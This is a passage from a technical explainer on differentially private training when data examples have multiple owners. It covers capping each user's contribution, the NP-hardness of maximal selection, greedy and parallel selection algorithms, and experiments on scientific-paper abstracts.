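Aden-Ali and colleagues make progress on the first question for examples with two owners. Their program also goes through the emails in a fixed order and skips those whose owners have reached a limit, but a noisy counter stops each person at a random point between k and a somewhat higher limit. If Alice joins, only the people who share a selected email with her have an extra email to count, and the noise in their counters hides it. With slightly different random draws for those few people, every other choice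 is exactly the same as without her, so the chain reaction stops at Alice's direct contacts.

The selection uses part of the privacy budget, and the training noise has to cover the higher limit. That limit is about k + ln(1/δ)/ε², ignoring constants. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a cap of 10 emails would rise to about 24. If no user exceeds k, the program keeps everything. Otherwise, it keeps at least half as many emails as the largest possible selection with a cap of k.

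Totals allow a simpler method. In the chain above, Alice's arrival replaces every selected email, but their number only rises from two to three. If the company is adding up values between 0 and 1, however, the new emails could have very different values from the old ones. Aden-Ali and colleagues solve this by going through the emails from the highest value to the lowest. The values along a chain reaction then never increase, so the total changes by

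x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − …,

which lies between 0 and x₁. A new user can start at most k such chains, so the total changes by at most k.

The same idea extends to sums of gradients. For convex problems, this extension matches the error bound that would apply if no user exceeded the cap. But for m examples and d parameters, it takes roughly dm times as long as ordinary sampled training, which is too slow for language models. The method with noisy counters runs only once, before training, and adds little time.

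*Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) also addresses the question for ordinary graphs and leaves the hypergraph version open. Neither paper covers an email with a sender and two recipients.

Database researchers have node-level methods for records with any number of owners, but only for counts and sums. In a social network, for example, each friendship belongs to two people, and one person may have 5,000 friendships. Qiu, Xiao and Yang (2026) explain in *DP-S4S* that the most accurate methods cap each person's influence by solving a linear program, and repeat this for many possible caps because the best cap depends on private data. This is too slow for large databases. Their method runs on a random sample of the joined records. Its error was less than a tenth that of an earlier method that sampled users.

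### Why keeping the most examples is hard

A company that accepts fixed-graph DP can use any selection that respects the cap and ignores the text. It would normally want the largest one, because a larger pool needs less noise. If each example has only one owner, the company just keeps up to k examples from each user. Ganesh and colleagues prove that finding the largest selection is NP-hard when examples can have several owners, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

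The proof uses *independent set*, a problem known to be NP-hard. Given a network of points and lines, the task is to find the largest set of points in which no two are joined by a line. We can turn this into a capping problem as follows.

1. Make one example for each point.
2. Make one user for each line. This user owns the two examples at the ends of the line.
3. Set k = 1.

Two examples can now both stay only if they have no owner in common, so no line joins their points. The largest selection of examples is therefore the largest independent set, and a fast algorithm for capping would also find that set. Capping is NP-hard even if no example has more than three owners. In general, even approximating the best selection within a constant factor is NP-hard. If every example has at most two owners, the task is a form of matching, for which efficient algorithms exist.

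### The greedy algorithm

Ganesh and colleagues use a simple greedy algorithm instead. It sorts the examples by their number of owners, smallest first, then goes through the list once and keeps each example whose owners all have fewer than k kept examples so far. An example with ten owners counts toward ten users' caps, so leaving it until last usually makes room for more examples.

With k = 2, the algorithm processes the five emails in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. It keeps emails 1 and 3, which fills Bob's quota. It then skips 4, keeps 5 and skips 2. It keeps three emails in total, the largest possible number, but not the same three as before.

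If no example has more than r owners, the greedy algorithm keeps at least 1/r of the maximum number of examples. Each example it selects takes up one place in each owner's cap, so it can displace at most r examples from the best selection.

In practice it came much closer. Ganesh and colleagues applied it to the abstracts of 1.7 million scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as its owners. For comparison, they used an integer program to look for the true maximum, with one yes-or-no variable per paper and one constraint per author. The solver finished only for caps of 2 and 3.

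| Cap k | Method | Abstracts kept, no repeats | Records kept, repeats allowed | Different abstracts among those records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Greedy | 370,019 | 442,902 | 370,019 |
| 2 | Integer program | 374,663 | 462,001 | 231,335 |
| 3 | Greedy | 475,831 | 651,409 | 475,831 |
| 3 | Integer program | 482,128 | 692,943 | 231,429 |

Without repeats, the greedy algorithm kept about 98.7% as many abstracts as the largest possible selection at both k = 2 and k = 3. Its smaller pool required at most 1.25% more noise and raised the test loss by at most 0.25%. The cap itself excludes far more abstracts, since even the largest possible selection keeps only about 22% of them at k = 2 and 28% at k = 3.

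### When repeats help

If the company allows repeats, the largest pool is no longer the best. The integer program fills authors' quotas with copies of single-author papers, because each copy takes only one place in one author's quota. At k = 3, two thirds of its records are repeats, and models trained on its pools did worse than those trained on the greedy algorithm's pools. The greedy algorithm goes through the whole dataset once before it repeats anything, so it loses no variety.

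Greedy repeats helped at every ε on the abstracts but only at small ε in the synthetic classification task, where they helped up to a larger ε if some users had many more examples than others. Ganesh and colleagues think this is because more users then fall short of the cap, which leaves a smaller pool and more noise. With a million examples and a cap of 1, the uneven dataset's pool was 56% as large as the even dataset's when users had two examples on average, and 32% as large when they had eight.

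### The bias towards examples with few owners

The greedy algorithm can keep a physics paper with 500 authors only if all 500 are still below the cap, and it considers that paper last. The subset it selects is therefore biased towards papers with few authors. Compared with using a random subset of the same size, this bias hurt the model about as much as cutting ε by a factor of √2 or more.

Ganesh and colleagues also trained on a random subset of the papers with more authors than the median. The results were at least as good as with a random subset of all papers, so for this task the cap tends to discard the most useful abstracts.

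They tried to correct this by alternating between papers with few and many authors, in 80 different proportions. However, papers with many authors use up more places, which shrinks the pool and increases the noise. On the abstracts, plain greedy selection still worked best at every ε from 4 to 64. In the synthetic task, where they made the correct answers depend on the number of owners, a compromise improved accuracy noticeably. A company should therefore start with the largest pool and try a correction only if it has reason to think widely shared examples differ greatly from the rest.

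The experiment with abstracts used a very small language model and noise calculated for batches 4 to 128 times larger than the real ones, so the stated values of ε do not apply to those training runs. Noise calculated for the real batches would have been higher, which would probably have strengthened the case for a large pool.

### Correlated noise with shared examples

In the same experiments, DP-SGD did better on the abstracts than correlated noise, but only DP-SGD benefited from amplification by sampling. The usual way to combine sampling with correlated noise divides the users into b groups and samples from one group at a time. Any example whose owners are in different groups must be discarded. Dong and Ganesh point out that if every pair of users shares one example, only about 1/b of the examples remain.

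Their sampling scheme avoids this loss. When examples have several owners, it drops any newly drawn example that shares an owner with one drawn in the previous b − 1 steps. A user can therefore take part in at most one of any b consecutive steps, though possibly with several examples in that step.

An example that the scheme draws and then drops still blocks others. The proof depends on this rule, though it seems wasteful. Under it, other people's examples can only reduce how often Alice takes part, so the worst case is a dataset that contains only her examples. If dropped examples did not block others, Bob's email could keep one of Alice's out of an early batch and so allow another of hers into a later one. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that this less wasteful rule is just as private.

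They tested the scheme on abstracts with at least two authors, using a cap of 2 with repeats. It gave a lower loss than DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, but DP-SGD was better at ε = 1. Correlated noise without sampling failed to train at ε = 1 and 2, so DP-SGD's earlier advantage on this kind of data seems to have come from sampling. Above ε = 1, a company that can use the new scheme has good reason to prefer it, although its guarantee is still fixed-graph DP.

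### Selecting examples in parallel

The greedy algorithm handles one example at a time because each decision depends on earlier ones, which makes it too slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* describes a version that many machines can run in parallel. All users share one random ranking of the examples, and the algorithm repeats the following round.

1. Each user with free places proposes their highest-ranked remaining examples, one for each free place.
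2. The algorithm keeps an example only if all its owners proposed it.
3. It removes all remaining examples of any user who has reached the cap.

Suppose the ranking of the five emails is 3, 2, 4, 5, 1, and the cap is 2. Alice proposes emails 2 and 1, Bob 3 and 2, Carol 2 and 4, and Dave 3 and 5. Emails 2 and 3 are the only ones that all their owners proposed, so the algorithm keeps them. Bob has now reached the cap, so the algorithm removes emails 1 and 4. In the second round, Carol and Dave both propose email 5, and the algorithm keeps it.

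No user can exceed the cap, because users never propose more examples than they have free places for. The shared ranking ensures progress, since all owners of the highest-ranked remaining example will propose it. With separate rankings, the process could get stuck. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have one free place each and each pair shares one email. If Alice prefers the email with Bob, Bob the one with Carol, and Carol the one with Alice, the two owners of an email never both propose it.

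If the rounds continue until no examples are left, they select exactly the same examples as the one-at-a-time greedy algorithm would with the same ranking. A company could therefore rank examples by their number of owners, break ties at random, and get a greedy selection of the kind that reached 98.7% of the maximum on the abstracts. A purely random ranking would favour examples with few owners less strongly, but would probably keep fewer examples.

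The paper reports no experiments, so the algorithm's speed and the size of its selections on real data are unknown. Ponomareva and colleagues write that the algorithm can scale to datasets too large for one machine, but they give no measurements either. Speed depends mostly on the number of rounds. If a long chain of emails is ranked from one end to the other and the cap is 1, each round settles only one more email. With a random ranking, many parts of the chain can proceed at once. A company can also stop after a fixed number of rounds. The cap still holds, and the company loses only the examples that later rounds would have added.
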